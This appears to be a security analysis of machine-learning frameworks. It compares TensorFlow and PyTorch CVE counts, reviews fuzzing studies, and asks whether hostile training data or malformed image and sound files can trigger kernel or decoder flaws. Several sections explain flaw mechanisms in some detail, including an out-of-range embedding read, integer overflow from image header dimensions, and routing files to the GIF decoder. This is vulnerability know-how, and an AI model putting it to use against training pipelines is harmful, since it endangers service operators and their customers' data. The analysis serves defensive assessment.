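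This reply is convincing for complete models, which contain instructions. It is weaker for files meant to contain only weights, since safetensors shows that a format can store weights without any way to run code. Weights can still be harmful, though. TensorFlow's earlier policy describes a graph in which a number in the checkpoint determines whether a safe or an unsafe branch runs, so an attacker needs to change only that number. Few ordinary vision-language models work like that, so safetensors removes most of the risk from a weights file, provided the code that uses the weights is trustworthy.

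Much of the remaining disagreement concerns what a setting's name leads people to expect. Digregorio and colleagues asked 53 people with experience of loading or sharing models to rate their comfort with short loading scripts. Turning on Keras's safe mode raised average comfort from 4.5 to 7.8 out of 10 and reduced the number worried about arbitrary code execution from 44 to 8. PyTorch's weights-only setting raised comfort less, from 5.9 to 7.0, and the researchers suggest that its less reassuring name may be one reason. They recruited participants through social media and professional contacts, so the results are only indicative. Some of the extra comfort was justified, because safe mode does block the simplest attacks.

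Security specialists made the same mistake. According to OSV's *GHSA-36rr-ww3j-vrjv*, the person who reported the HDF5 problem asked several colleagues, all cybersecurity researchers, what they would expect to happen, and none expected Keras to ignore the setting, even after reading the documentation. The reporter wanted Keras at least to raise an error when it could not apply safe mode. That seems a reasonable minimum, and it doesn't require the framework to be a sandbox.

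Users also hold PyTorch to its promises. In February 2026 Alexander Lent commented in Red Hat's bug tracker on another flaw in weights-only loading, and argued that any such flaw is a real security issue because "it's supposed to be a safe function". PyTorch's maintainers have done some of the work this implies by cooperating on an audit of the code that loads PTE files, a format for running models on phones and other small devices. OSTIF, a nonprofit that organises security audits of open-source software, reports 42 findings with security impact, 8 of them high-severity. Most concerned missing checks on data from the model file. Under a strict reading of "models are programs", users would be responsible for hostile PTE files and the audit would have been unnecessary.

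Outside researchers and CVE registries don't have to follow a framework's policy. On 4 December 2026 Debian, a Linux distribution that tracks vulnerabilities in the software it packages, listed eight recent CVEs for PyTorch's loading of model files and checkpoints, none of them fixed in any Debian release. Four involve rebuilding objects from untrusted files, which PyTorch's maintainers already tell users not to do. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-139* (2026) records a flaw in loading PyTorch's pt2 model files, rated 7.8 out of 10 for severity. Someone had reported it to the project through a proposed code change, but the maintainers had not responded. The entry gives no reason, so readers cannot tell whether the maintainers rejected the report under their policy or had not yet looked at it.

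## What do the hundreds of framework CVEs count?

Public trackers disagree about how many CVEs each framework has. For TensorFlow, RadicalNotion.AI's *Google tensorflow Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists 432 since 2019, watchstack.io's *tensorflow* lists 439, and imfht's *tensorflow* lists 403. The imfht page groups CVEs by vendor name, so it includes some Keras flaws and probably misses TensorFlow flaws filed under Google's name. cybersecurity-help.cz's *Known vulnerabilities in TensorFlow TensorFlow* has only 16 entries because it puts flaws that were published together in a single bulletin.

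PyTorch's totals are much smaller. stack.watch's *Pytorch* lists 22 CVEs for PyTorch itself, while Corgea, a software-security company, lists 45 advisories for the package that users install. Removing 13 duplicate entries and one withdrawn advisory from Corgea's list leaves 31. The remaining gap is probably due to labelling, since stack.watch warns that some flaws may appear under a different product name.

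The yearly figures below come from stack.watch's PyTorch and *Google Tensorflow* pages. The PyTorch column also includes companion products such as TorchServe, which runs finished models, and the image library torchvision.

| Year | TensorFlow CVEs | PyTorch CVEs, with companion products |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 7 | None listed |
| 2020 | 35 | None listed |
| 2021 | 201 | None listed |
| 2022 | 164 | 1 |
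| 2023 | 22 | 2 |
| 2024 | 1 | 3 |
| 2025 | 2 | 16 |
| 2026 | 0 (to April) | 4 (to November) |

The counts in the TensorFlow column are slightly too low for recent years because they omit a 2025 flaw in compiling convolutions (listed by watchstack.io) and a 2026 flaw in plugin loading (listed by vuln.today). Even so, 365 of the 432 CVEs date from 2021 and 2022, and very few have appeared since early 2023.

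*On Security Weaknesses and Vulnerabilities in Deep Learning Systems* describes the growth in TensorFlow vulnerabilities as exponential, from 34 in 2020 to 243 in 2021 and 407 by January 2023. The last two figures are running totals. stack.watch's yearly CVE counts add up to exactly 243 by the end of 2021 and 407 by the end of 2022, so the number of new CVEs fell by 18% in 2022.

### Where the CVEs come from

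A few teams reported most of the TensorFlow flaws. TensorFlow's own advisory list has 200 entries for 2021, and about 175 of them credit security researchers at two Chinese companies, Qihoo 360 and Baidu. Of the 170 entries for 2022, 42 credit a laboratory at Brown University. The entries cover one operation after another, each failing on an empty tensor, a negative size or a zero. This pattern suggests fuzzing, which is running a program on many unusual inputs and recording which ones make it fail.

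The Brown laboratory developed its fuzzer, *IvySyn*, with a researcher at Columbia University and presented it at the USENIX Security conference in 2023. Earlier tools fuzzed the frameworks' Python functions, which generally don't declare their argument types, so a person had to specify the types for each function or write code to supply suitable arguments. The researchers started instead with the operator kernels, which are written in C++ and declare their argument types, so they could automate the whole process.

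IvySyn searches the framework's source code for kernels and adds fuzzing code to each one, except those that share data with other parts of the program. It then runs the framework developers' own tests. When a test reaches a kernel, IvySyn calls that kernel repeatedly with altered inputs, so the kernel runs in realistic surroundings. The researchers chose the alterations by studying earlier TensorFlow CVEs and PyTorch bug reports. They include random dimensions, extreme values, empty shapes and zeros.

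A crash inside a kernel doesn't show that a user of the framework could cause it. IvySyn therefore finds the Python function that calls the kernel and writes a short Python script that passes it the same bad input. It tested 1,159 kernels, found crashes in 184 of them, and wrote working scripts for 135 in under three seconds. Most of the failures to produce a working script were in PyTorch, where 31 of the crashing kernels had no Python function that called them directly. The developers of the two frameworks fixed 61 previously unknown flaws as a result and assigned 39 CVEs.

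The researchers also examined whether the 135 scripts could do more than cause a crash. In 104 cases they could not, because the program had divided by zero, stopped itself, or tried to use an address that pointed nowhere. In 27 cases, or one in five, the kernel read or wrote memory in a way that an attacker might be able to control. Of those 27, 19 were in PyTorch. The analysis tool could not examine the other four scripts, which ran on GPUs. IvySyn does not automate the step from a crash to an attack on a real application. The researchers say that an application's handling of user input determines whether its users could trigger a flaw.

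More recent tools use language models to write the tests. *May the Feedback Be with You!* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a fuzzer called FUEL, in which one model summarises what happened in the previous test and another uses the summary to write the next program. FUEL runs each program both step by step and in compiled form, where the framework first rewrites the program to make it faster, and treats any difference in the results as a possible bug. It found 104 bugs, of which developers confirmed 93, and 14 received CVEs. The models cost about $41 for the whole evaluation, or $0.39 per bug. Switching to Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 increased the number of bugs found in 1,000 rounds from six to eight, at nearly six times the price. Models have improved a great deal since, so the supply of cheap bug reports will probably grow.

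Old bug reports can also help find new bugs. In *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) had a language model extract the pattern behind a known bug, find functions that do a similar job, and write a test to check them for the same fault. Their tool found 79 new bugs in PyTorch, TensorFlow and MindSpore, 12 of which received CVEs. Thirty-one of the 79 were silent, meaning that the program gave a wrong result or misbehaved without any error. About three quarters of the silent bugs had been in PyTorch for more than three years.

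Conventional fuzzing also still finds bugs. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Coverage-Guided Fuzzing for Testing Deep Learning Library APIs* (2025) tested FlashFuzz, a tool that keeps inputs that reach new parts of the code and alters them further. After eight hours on each function, FlashFuzz had found 20 new bugs in PyTorch and 22 in TensorFlow. *GPU-Fuzz* (2026) targeted GPU kernels and found 13 new bugs, most of them memory errors that did not crash the program.

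### What inflates the count

Many TensorFlow CVEs are for safety checks that stop the whole program when they detect something unexpected. Stopping prevents memory corruption but also ends the job, and TensorFlow's maintainers used to count that as a vulnerability. Of IvySyn's 39 CVEs, 22 were for stops of this kind.

PyTorch does not stop itself this way, which makes the two frameworks hard to compare by CVE count. If these stops are left out, IvySyn could cause a crash from Python in 30 of TensorFlow's 412 tested kernels (7.3%) and 49 of PyTorch's 747 (6.6%). By that measure the frameworks were about equally fragile, yet TensorFlow has roughly 14 times as many CVEs as PyTorch, which has 31 on Corgea's corrected list.

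TensorFlow's maintainers also published flaws in large batches. Version 2.5.0 fixed the flaws in 108 of the advisories from 2021, so one upgrade removed the problems described in a quarter of all TensorFlow CVEs. The number of flaws per advisory varied. TensorFlow Lite, the version for phones and small devices, had 15 separate advisories in that release for dividing by zero in different operations. A few months later, one advisory covered the same mistake in "most convolution operators".

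Some recent CVEs have no obvious attacker. Several PyTorch entries from September 2025 describe only incorrect or inconsistent results, such as a compiled pooling operation that gives different results from the ordinary version. These are real bugs, and a PyTorch developer told Yang and colleagues that silent errors are always a high priority. They could make the retailer's model worse, but an outsider gains nothing from them unless the wrong result feeds into a later security decision. TensorFlow has a similar entry about compiled code that returns random numbers. stack.watch files it under "Embedded Malicious Code", though nothing in the description supports that label.

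FUEL, a research project by Yang and colleagues, probably accounts for about half of PyTorch's 2025 CVEs. Yang and colleagues name three of their CVE numbers, which fall into two short ranges. Corgea's list has 12 PyTorch entries in those ranges and TensorFlow has two more, which together match the 14 CVEs that FUEL produced. The records are unreliable in places. Yang and colleagues use CVE-2025-46148 for a fault in compiled code that combines a padding operation with others, but the public entry with that number describes a wrong result from a distance function in uncompiled code.

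Other entries, such as the PyTorch pt2 loading flaw of March 2026 and the TensorFlow plugin flaw, require an attacker who can already run programs on the machine. These local flaws are much less important to a data-only service, but they matter more on a shared machine. For example, a TorchServe flaw published in November 2026 lets another local user replace a model's code through a predictable temporary folder and run code as the service.

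Severity scores are also confusing. TensorFlow's November 2021 CVEs include a division by zero that imfht lists at 5.5 out of 10, whereas a division by zero in a pooling operation, published in March 2023, scored 7.5. Most of the 7.5 scores in the 2023 batch are for crashes and are based on the assumption that a remote attacker can supply the bad argument without logging in. FUEL's TensorFlow convolution flaw also scored 7.5, although the flaw is that the compiler raises an error on a model that the ordinary version runs successfully. Sorting by score would put it ahead of many flaws that matter more.

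### What the count leaves out

CVEs also miss many fixes. *On Security Weaknesses and Vulnerabilities in Deep Learning Systems* counts 3,049 "vulnerabilities", of which only 443 are official CVEs. The rest come from searching code changes in five projects for words such as "crash", "overflow" and "validation", and reviewing the matches by hand. The search found 2,154 in TensorFlow and 217 in PyTorch up to January 2023, by which time stack.watch had recorded only one CVE for PyTorch.

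These extra items are fixes that look security-related, but nobody showed that each one was exploitable. The researchers also tuned their search terms against TensorFlow's advisories, so they may have missed fixes that PyTorch's developers described differently. Still, the 217 suggest that PyTorch's short CVE list mostly reflects how its developers recorded bugs. Of the five projects, only TensorFlow maintained its own list of security advisories.

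Silent memory errors may be the most serious omission from the CVE count. An ordinary crash is easy to notice, but a GPU kernel that reads or writes the wrong memory can keep running. *GPU-Fuzz* disclosed its 13 bugs in public issue reports, and by publication several developers had acknowledged the bugs reported to them. An operator who watches only CVE feeds could miss such reports.

### Why did TensorFlow's numbers collapse?

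TensorFlow's CVEs fell from 164 in 2022 to 22 in 2023, and nearly all of the 2023 entries came out in one batch that March. The drop probably doesn't mean that researchers had found most of the bugs, because FlashFuzz found slightly more new bugs in TensorFlow than in PyTorch in 2025.

The change in policy fits the drop better. Under the current rules, as TensorFlow's maintainers explain them, most crashes that need a strange model no longer qualify, and such crashes make up most of the old entries. But the known dates can't show that the change caused the drop. TensorFlow's policy still had the broader definition in 2019, and a stored copy shows that it had the stricter wording by May 2024, so the change could have come before or after the last big batch.

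Another explanation is that few people report these bugs. Qihoo 360's researchers supplied 15 of the 20 advisories in the March 2023 batch, so the count would have fallen sharply if that team had stopped reporting. Researchers also have reasons to prefer PyTorch. Yang and colleagues found that its developers confirm and fix bugs faster, so they ran some of their experiments only on PyTorch. Its developers had fixed 53 of the 98 bugs they reported, while TensorFlow's developers had confirmed all six they reported to TensorFlow but fixed none.

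These explanations probably reinforce each other, since a team has less reason to look for crashes that will no longer earn it a CVE. Either way, TensorFlow's near-zero count since 2023 is weak evidence that its kernels have become safer, and the rise in PyTorch's count in 2025 is equally weak evidence that PyTorch has become more dangerous.

### Has anyone exploited these flaws?

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. RadicalNotion.AI and watchstack.io both report that it contains none of TensorFlow's CVEs. But RadicalNotion.AI reports a "known public exploit" for 260 of the 432, while watchstack.io reports exploit code for two.

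The larger number probably counts scripts that reproduce a crash. TensorFlow's advisories often included one, and GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Tensorflow package* reprints several. Each is a few lines of Python that call an operation with a bad argument. Such a script helps a developer fix the bug but does not show that an attacker can reach it.

Another measure is the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which estimates the probability that someone will try to exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. watchstack.io gives TensorFlow's CVEs an average of 0.39%. A 2025 flaw in TensorFlow Serving, which runs models as a network service, could let an attacker crash the server remotely without logging in, yet vuln.today lists its score as only 0.1%.

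Attackers have, however, exploited flaws in software that accepts commands over a network. In May 2025 CISA added a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building and running AI workflows, to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities. The flaw let anyone who could reach the server run code on it without logging in. An attacker can find such a server by scanning the internet and take it over with one request, whereas a flaw in a pooling kernel offers no comparable way in.

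The absence of known attacks on kernels is still weaker evidence than it seems. CISA can list an attack only after someone notices it, and a training job that crashes on a customer's file looks like any other failed job. EPSS relies largely on attacks that security sensors detect, and few of those sensors monitor activity inside training clusters. A careful attacker who used a silent memory error to read another customer's data might leave little trace in either source.

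An attacker who can get a pipeline to load a malicious dataset or model file, as in the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, also has little reason to spend weeks turning a kernel crash into a working exploit.

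## Can training data alone trigger a flaw in an operator kernel?

Training data can trigger a minority of the known kernel flaws, and the usual result is a crash. The scripts in TensorFlow's advisories call the flawed operation directly, which a retailer who can only send photographs and captions cannot do. For the retailer to trigger the flaw, the company's training program has to use that operation, and the part of the input that triggers the flaw has to come from the retailer's examples.

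### What an example decides

A training example can set its pixels, tokens, dimensions, label values and box coordinates, as well as how many labels or boxes it contains. The training program fixes which operations run, their attributes, and each tensor's numeric type.

This rules out many of the flaws that fuzzing finds. *IvySyn* reports 49 scripts that crash PyTorch. In 34 of them, the altered argument was a single number or a list, not a tensor, and such arguments are mostly attributes. Hostile data might trigger the crashes in the other 15 (31%), but only if a training program runs the affected operation.

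Their TensorFlow results are harder to divide, because TensorFlow's kernels can take even settings such as an axis as tensors. Of the project's 39 CVEs, 24 involved odd or empty shapes and 8 extreme values. The other 7 came from putting valid arguments in the wrong places, which no training example can do.

### What preprocessing takes away

Before an example reaches the model, the pipeline usually narrows the sender's control in several ways:

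- Decoding an ordinary image produces whole numbers from 0 to 255, so a pixel cannot be infinite or NaN ("not a number", the result of an undefined calculation).
- Resizing fixes the dimensions of every image.
- Tokenization turns any text into numbers from the tokenizer's own list.
- Truncation limits how long a text can be.
- Padding turns an empty caption into a full row whenever the same batch contains a normal one.
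- Shape checks in the framework reject tensors that don't fit together, and the program gets an ordinary error message.

The company's vision-language pipeline may skip some of these steps. Many vision-language models keep pictures near their original resolution and cut larger ones into more pieces, so the sender still influences tensor shapes. The pipeline may also leave truncation off, and numeric tables and pre-tokenized text bypass the decoder and the tokenizer.

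An attacker who controls the length of training examples may not need a kernel flaw, because one extremely long example can use up the GPU's memory and stop the job. This attack won't have a CVE.

### Fifteen flaws by the control they need

The table sorts 15 flaws by what an attacker would have to control. The numbers beginning with TFSA come from TensorFlow's advisory list. The last column is a judgement about typical programs, since the public records rarely mention any programs.

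| Flaw | Trigger | Control needed | Training program that would pass it on |
|---|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow QuantizedConv2D, division by zero (TFSA-2021-016) | Invalid arguments | Direct call | None in ordinary training |
| TensorFlow MaxPool3DGradGrad, memory error (CVE-2021-29576) | Invalid arguments | Direct call | None in ordinary training |
| TensorFlow FusedBatchNormGrad, memory error (CVE-2021-41223) | Tensors with inconsistent shapes | Direct call | None, because the framework supplies matching shapes |
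| PyTorch quantized sigmoid, improper initialization (CVE-2025-2149) | Scale or zero-point setting | Attribute | None, because the program sets both |
| PyTorch lstm_cell, memory corruption (CVE-2025-3001) | Probably mismatched arguments | Direct call | None in ordinary training |
| PyTorch pad_packed_sequence, memory corruption (CVE-2025-2998) | Probably a malformed sequence object | Direct call | None, if the program builds the object from real text |
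| PyTorch ctc_loss, crash (CVE-2025-3730) | Empty batch | Shape | A speech trainer that discards every recording in a batch |
| TensorFlow LSTM, forced stop (TFSA-2020-033) | Zero-length input | Shape | A text or speech trainer, if the whole batch is empty |
| TensorFlow DrawBoundingBoxesV2, memory corruption (TFSA-2021-059) | Boxes without four coordinates | Shape | An object-detection trainer that draws unchecked labels |
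| TensorFlow nested map_fn, memory disclosure (CVE-2021-37679) | Rows of unequal length | Shape, in a program with the right structure | One that nests these loops over uneven data |
| TensorFlow EditDistance, out-of-bounds write (CVE-2022-29208) | Negative coordinate | Value | A speech trainer that reads label coordinates from a file |
| TensorFlow crop_and_resize, crash (CVE-2020-15266) | Very large box coordinate | Value | A detector that crops around unchecked boxes |
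| TensorFlow candidate sampler, out-of-bounds read (CVE-2022-41880) | Label above the allowed range | Value | A recommendation model that uses certain sampled losses |
| TensorFlow segment operations, crash (TFSA-2021-200) | Very large group number | Value | A graph model that takes group numbers from a file |
| TensorFlow histogram_fixed_width, crash (TFSA-2022-080) | NaN | Value | One that plots unchecked numeric columns |

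TensorFlow's developers had fixed all of its flaws in the table by version 2.11. According to GitLab, patches also exist for PyTorch's ctc_loss and lstm_cell. A company running old versions would still have the flaws, and new flaws can follow the same patterns.

Only an attacker who can already write code or settings can exploit the flaws in the first six rows. QuantizedConv2D does its arithmetic in small integers so that finished models need less compute, while ordinary training uses the standard convolution. MaxPool3DGradGrad computes a second derivative of three-dimensional pooling, but training normally needs only first derivatives, and a photograph in the training data cannot make the program compute a second one. GCVE's *CVE-2021-29576*, an entry in a public vulnerability database, classifies the MaxPool3DGradGrad flaw as a failure to keep operations within a memory buffer.

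The same goes for recurrent cells, which process a sequence one step at a time. PyTorch's pad_packed_sequence unpacks a batch of texts that the program has packed together by length. A sender chooses the lengths, but PyTorch's packing function builds the packed batch and checks the lengths. The model's design determines the tensor sizes that lstm_cell receives.

A flaw's severity is a poor guide to whether data can reach it. One of the worst flaws *IvySyn* describes is in the PyTorch helper _remove_batch_dim, where a caller can write any eight bytes at a position they choose, but nothing in a dataset sets that position. By contrast, 22 of the 25 TensorFlow crashes that *IvySyn* reports from extreme values were deliberate safety stops.

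### EditDistance

EditDistance counts how many insertions, deletions and substitutions it takes to turn one sequence into another. Speech-recognition programs use it during training to compare the model's transcript with the correct one.

The operation receives both transcripts as sparse tensors, which list the coordinates and value of each entry instead of storing every cell. Some coordinates identify which sentence in the batch an entry belongs to, and the kernel uses them to calculate where in its output to write that sentence's score. It checked that this position was not past the end of the output, but not that it was at least zero. As OSV's *CVE-2022-29208* (2022) explains, a negative position could crash the program. It could also make the kernel write to memory before the start of the output. NVD's *CVE-2022-29208* (2022), from the US government's National Vulnerability Database,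 classifies the flaw as an out-of-bounds write.

*IvySyn*, whose researchers found the flaw, considers it critical because an attacker who controls where a program writes may be able to take over the program. The fix added the missing comparison with zero. TensorFlow lists two more advisories for the same operation, one for a null pointer in 2021 and one for an integer overflow in 2023.

In a typical speech trainer, the transcripts arrive as text, and the program converts them to sparse form itself, numbering the coordinates up from zero. A hostile transcript can change the characters and the length but cannot make a coordinate negative. Some datasets, however, store labels in sparse form already, and if the program doesn't check those coordinates, whoever wrote the file can make one negative. Training data alone can therefore trigger the EditDistance flaw in some programs, though probably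 not in most.

### Other flaws that data could reach

The candidate sampler case requires the fewest assumptions. A model that chooses among a million products can train faster by comparing the right answer with a random sample of wrong ones instead of all of them. The program passes the label recorded as correct to a sampling operation. According to NVD's *CVE-2022-41880*, a label above the allowed range made this operation read outside its memory. If a shop's catalogue has only 500,000 products but its purchase records include product 900,000, the bad label is an ordinary number in a column of those records.

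Even so, the attacker gains little. The sampler in TensorFlow's matching advisory keeps a table of how often each class has appeared, whereas the standard sampled loss computes class probabilities from a formula, so a program would probably have to choose the table-based sampler to be vulnerable. The stray number that the kernel reads only adjusts the training loss. The program then usually looks up the label's weights in another table, and on a CPU that lookup rejects the label and stops the job.

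Object detectors can be vulnerable through their annotations, the boxes that mark where each object is. Some detectors crop the image around each box and resize the crop. According to NVD's *CVE-2020-15266*, when a box coordinate was very large, TensorFlow's CPU kernel received it as NaN and the program later crashed. One such coordinate in an annotation file could cause this crash, unless the program clips boxes to the edges of the image, as many do. The DrawBoundingBoxesV2 kernel assumed that every box had four coordinates. Most datasets store boxes in a fixed four-column layout, so someone would have to supply a differently shaped file to a program that didn't check it.

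CTC loss (connectionist temporal classification) trains speech recognisers on transcripts that don't mark when each sound occurs. VulDB's *Submit #553645* (2025), the report behind the PyTorch CVE, shows a crash when the batch is empty. PyTorch's usual loading code doesn't produce empty batches, but a speech trainer might drop recordings that are too short for their transcripts, so a customer who sent only such recordings could cause an empty batch. The LSTM flaw has a similar limitation, because padding prevents a zero-length input if the batch contains even one normal sentence.

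The segment operations add up values that belong to the same group. Models that work on graphs, such as networks of customers and products, can use them to combine information from neighbouring points, and the group numbers may come directly from the dataset. A histogram of numeric data is vulnerable in the same way, because a table, unlike a decoded photograph, can contain NaN.

CIRCL's *CVE-2021-37679* (2021), an entry from Luxembourg's computer-incident centre, describes a flaw that needs no hostile data. If a program nested one TensorFlow loop inside another, ran it on rows of unequal length, such as ordinary captions, and did not declare the type of the result, the output could include leftover contents of the program's memory. The programmer would have created the vulnerability, and an attacker would benefit only if they could see the output.

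### A token number that is too large

Language models begin by looking up each token in an embedding table, which has one row of numbers per token. If a table has 32,000 rows of 4,096 two-byte numbers, each row takes 8,192 bytes and the whole table takes 262,144,000 bytes. The valid token numbers run from 0 to 31,999.

Suppose an example contains token number 40,000. Its row would start at byte 327,680,000, which is 65,536,000 bytes past the end of the table. Without a check, the kernel would read 8,192 bytes from there and use them as the token's row. This flaw would be useful to an attacker because whoever writes the example could choose how far away the kernel reads, in steps of one row.

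PyTorch's CPU kernel compares each token number with the number of rows before reading, and raises an error about the index if the token number is out of range. The program then stops unless its code handles the error.

A GPU kernel cannot raise an ordinary Python error from one of its thousands of threads, so on Nvidia GPUs PyTorch's kernel uses an assertion, a test that halts the GPU work if it fails. Every later GPU operation in that process also fails, and the job has to restart. Because the CPU does not wait for the GPU to finish, the error message often points to an unrelated line of the program. PyTorch's standard builds for AMD GPUs have left such assertions out for speed, so the out-of-range read might go ahead there. TensorFlow's GPU lookup returns zeros for an out-of-range number, and training continues with a meaningless token.

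If nothing stops the read, the outcome depends on what is in memory at that distance. The program crashes if it doesn't own that memory. Otherwise, the read probably returns part of another layer's weights or some training data. The attacker still has to get that information out, and a customer of a data-only service sees only the training loss and the finished model. One stray row would change both very slightly. The risk is greater if the same process holds other customers' data.

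Text alone cannot normally produce token 40,000, because the tokenizer has only 32,000 entries, but a customer who sends pre-tokenized data can include that number directly. An out-of-range token can also appear by accident, for example when an engineer adds tokens to the tokenizer and forgets to enlarge the embedding table. An operator who sees this crash will therefore probably suspect a bug before an attack.

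Repeated crashes can still be expensive. Automatic restarts may not help, because a job that resumes from its last checkpoint may reach the same example and crash again. A simple check during ingestion that compares every token number with the size of the table avoids this.

### Who has to show that data gets through?

*IvySyn* assumes that the victim is a "wrapper" application, a product that takes requests from users and runs a framework internally. Its main example is IBM's Watson Discovery. IBM's notices about TensorFlow flaws in the product say that an attacker could exploit them "by sending a specially-crafted request". The paper compares its approach to testing a code library, where people generally report memory errors without studying every application that uses the library. Fixing the framework then protects all of those applications at once. But the paper does not show a request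 to Watson Discovery that reaches any of its 135 crashes.

TensorFlow's maintainers require a benign model and ask the reporter for an attack scenario that explains who can exploit the flaw and what they gain. PyTorch's ctc_loss flaw is also disputed. Ubuntu's *CVE-2025-3730* (2025) includes a note that the vulnerability's "real existence" is "still doubted" and refers to PyTorch's warning about unknown models. GitLab's version of the description leaves out the doubt. Debian lists several of the PyTorch flaws, including the one in pad_packed_sequence, but has not issued a security advisory for them.

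The attack labels in vulnerability databases do not establish whether training data alone can trigger a flaw. OSV scores the EditDistance flaw 7.1 out of 10, assuming the attacker already has a basic account on the machine. Cybersecurity Help's *Multiple vulnerabilities in TensorFlow* (2021) reports that a remote attacker can trigger the FusedBatchNormGrad flaw by supplying tensors of inconsistent shapes. In an ordinary training program, data is more likely to reach EditDistance than FusedBatchNormGrad, the opposite of what these labels suggest.

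The maintainers are asking the right question for a data-only service, because customers cannot call the framework themselves. But their test is too narrow. EditDistance measures errors, DrawBoundingBoxesV2 draws boxes on images for people to check, and histogram_fixed_width summarises numbers. All three usually run in the training script, outside the model, so a researcher could find a path from a customer's file to one of them and still have no TensorFlow Hub model to demonstrate it on.

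One experiment that would do a lot to resolve the disagreement is to run widely used training programs with their code and settings unchanged, alter only the dataset files, and watch for errors with a memory-checking tool. *IvySyn* already used such a tool to classify its crashes, but it changed the kernels' arguments directly. The maintainers' view would look right if months of altered files produced only error messages and safety stops, but even a few memory errors in popular programs would support the researchers. An easier first step would be to record which operations those programs run and compare them with the lists of known flaws, since a kernel that no program calls poses no risk to anyone training a model.

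None of the public records of these 15 flaws describes an attack that used training data alone. The published demonstrations for EditDistance and ctc_loss call the function directly. This is limited evidence that such an attack is impossible, because an advisory has to describe a flaw but not every way of reaching it. The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026 began with a malicious dataset, but it needed no kernel flaw.

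Attackers who can send files also have easier targets than operator kernels, such as image decoders. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-65918*, a malicious GIF can make the decoder in torchvision, PyTorch's image library, crash or disclose nearby memory. The attack works before the training program resizes, pads or checks the image.

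## What can a malformed media or tokenizer file do?

A malformed image, sound or video file can crash the program that opens it, make that program reveal part of its memory, or occasionally give the file's author control of the machine. The vulnerable code is usually in the decoder.

An image decoder uses the dimensions in the file's header to calculate how much memory the image needs, allocates that memory, and unpacks the compressed data into it. An image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, with one byte each for red, green and blue, needs 3 million bytes.

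The sizes a decoder uses come from the file, so the decoder has to check them. If a header gives a width and height of 40,000 pixels, the picture needs 4.8 billion bytes at three bytes per pixel. Unsigned 32-bit arithmetic can't represent numbers above 4,294,967,295, so a program that uses it to calculate the size gets 505,032,704 instead. If the decoder allocates that amount and then unpacks the whole picture, it overwrites whatever comes next in memory. Decoders can also go wrong when they use a length from the file that runs past the file's end, or when they round a size differently for allocating and unpacking.

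An attacker who controls only a file's bytes can reach such flaws, because a decoder takes its settings from the file, whereas most kernels take theirs from the training script. The file often determines which decoder runs, too. According to a summary by Wiz, a cloud-security company, torchvision's general image-reading functions look for the bytes that mark a GIF and pass any file that has them to the GIF decoder. A retailer's file named shirt.jpg could therefore still reach the GIF decoder.

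### Where decoding runs

Training jobs often decode files while the GPUs are working. Most PyTorch programs do this with DataLoader, which *torch.utils.data* (2025) documents. By default, DataLoader opens files in the main process, which also trains the model, so a decoder crash there ends the job. Jobs with many images usually use worker processes instead, because the GPUs would otherwise sit idle waiting for them. The workers read and decode the files and do any resizing.

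The workers exist for speed and provide almost no security. According to the documentation, each worker on Linux starts by default as a fork, a copy of the training process. The copy has the same user account, environment variables and open files, and starts with the same memory. Other start methods launch a fresh program, but still under the same account.

Someone who takes over a worker can therefore usually read whatever the training job can read, which may include other customers' files on shared storage and the access token for uploading the finished model. Even if the file only crashes the worker, the job tends to stop, because DataLoader detects the loss and raises an error in the main process.

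The fine-tuning company could decode everything during ingestion and store the pixels, but a photograph that takes 3 megabytes as raw pixels might take a few hundred kilobytes as a JPEG. Many pipelines therefore keep the compressed files and decode them again on every pass through the data.

### Fifteen flaws in 2017

In an early security study of TensorFlow, Caffe (a framework then popular for image recognition) and Torch (PyTorch's predecessor), Xiao and colleagues found that all three relied heavily on outside code. Caffe had about 127,000 lines of its own code but depended on 137 other libraries, and TensorFlow loaded 97 Python modules.

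The study lists 15 CVEs, all in those dependencies. Eleven were in OpenCV, a computer-vision library that Caffe and Torch used to open images, and two were in libraries for less common image formats. The other two, which affected TensorFlow programs, were in Python's module for WAV sound files and in NumPy, the standard Python library for arrays. Twelve of the 15 entries describe crashes, hangs or exhausted memory, and three describe overflows.

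The NumPy flaw was in an array-padding function that looped forever when given an empty array. The researchers showed that a crafted sound file could hang a popular sample program that classifies city noises.

A much worse flaw, in OpenCV, let an attacker run commands on the machine that opened a malicious image. A BMP image can contain a palette, which is a list of the colours it uses. OpenCV reserved memory for 256 colours but took the number of colours from the file, so a file that gave a larger number made OpenCV write past the end of that memory. The researchers crafted such an image and got a remote shell when Caffe's sample image-classification program opened it.

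That program classified images and did not train a model, but a training program that loads images through OpenCV uses the same code. The paper does not report which of the operating system's protections were active, so it is hard to tell how well the attack would have worked on an ordinary server. It does show that an attacker could use an image to take over a machine-learning program without touching the model.

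Xiao and colleagues also explained why their usual method, fuzzing, worked poorly on the models themselves. Many fuzzers look for inputs that make a program take a new path through its code. In a program that recognises handwritten digits, nearly every image takes the same path, because all images go through the same layers of calculation. A decoder, however, makes a new decision at almost every field it reads, so fuzzers and attackers have far more paths to explore.

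A framework and an ordinary image viewer sometimes read the same file differently, so someone reviewing the training images could see a harmless picture while the model learns from something else. An attacker could use this to hide poisoned examples without corrupting memory.

### Image decoders since 2023

The best-known recent image flaw was in libwebp, the standard library for WebP images. In 2023, Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, found spyware that attacked iPhones through malicious images. When decoding an image, libwebp built a lookup table in a fixed amount of memory, and a malformed image could describe a table too large to fit. Pillow, the most common Python image library, includes its own copy of libwebp, so machine-learning pipelines that used Pillow also needed the update.

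The torchvision GIF flaw of July 2026 is much milder. torchvision correctly calculated how many bytes were left in the file, but then copied as many as the GIF decoder requested. A truncated file could therefore make it read past the end of the file's data in memory. NVD does not list code execution among the possible results.

In a training job, the GIF decoder would probably turn the leaked bytes into pixels that go only to the model, so a customer of a data-only service would struggle to recover them. The leak would be more useful to an attacker if the service showed customers previews of their pictures.

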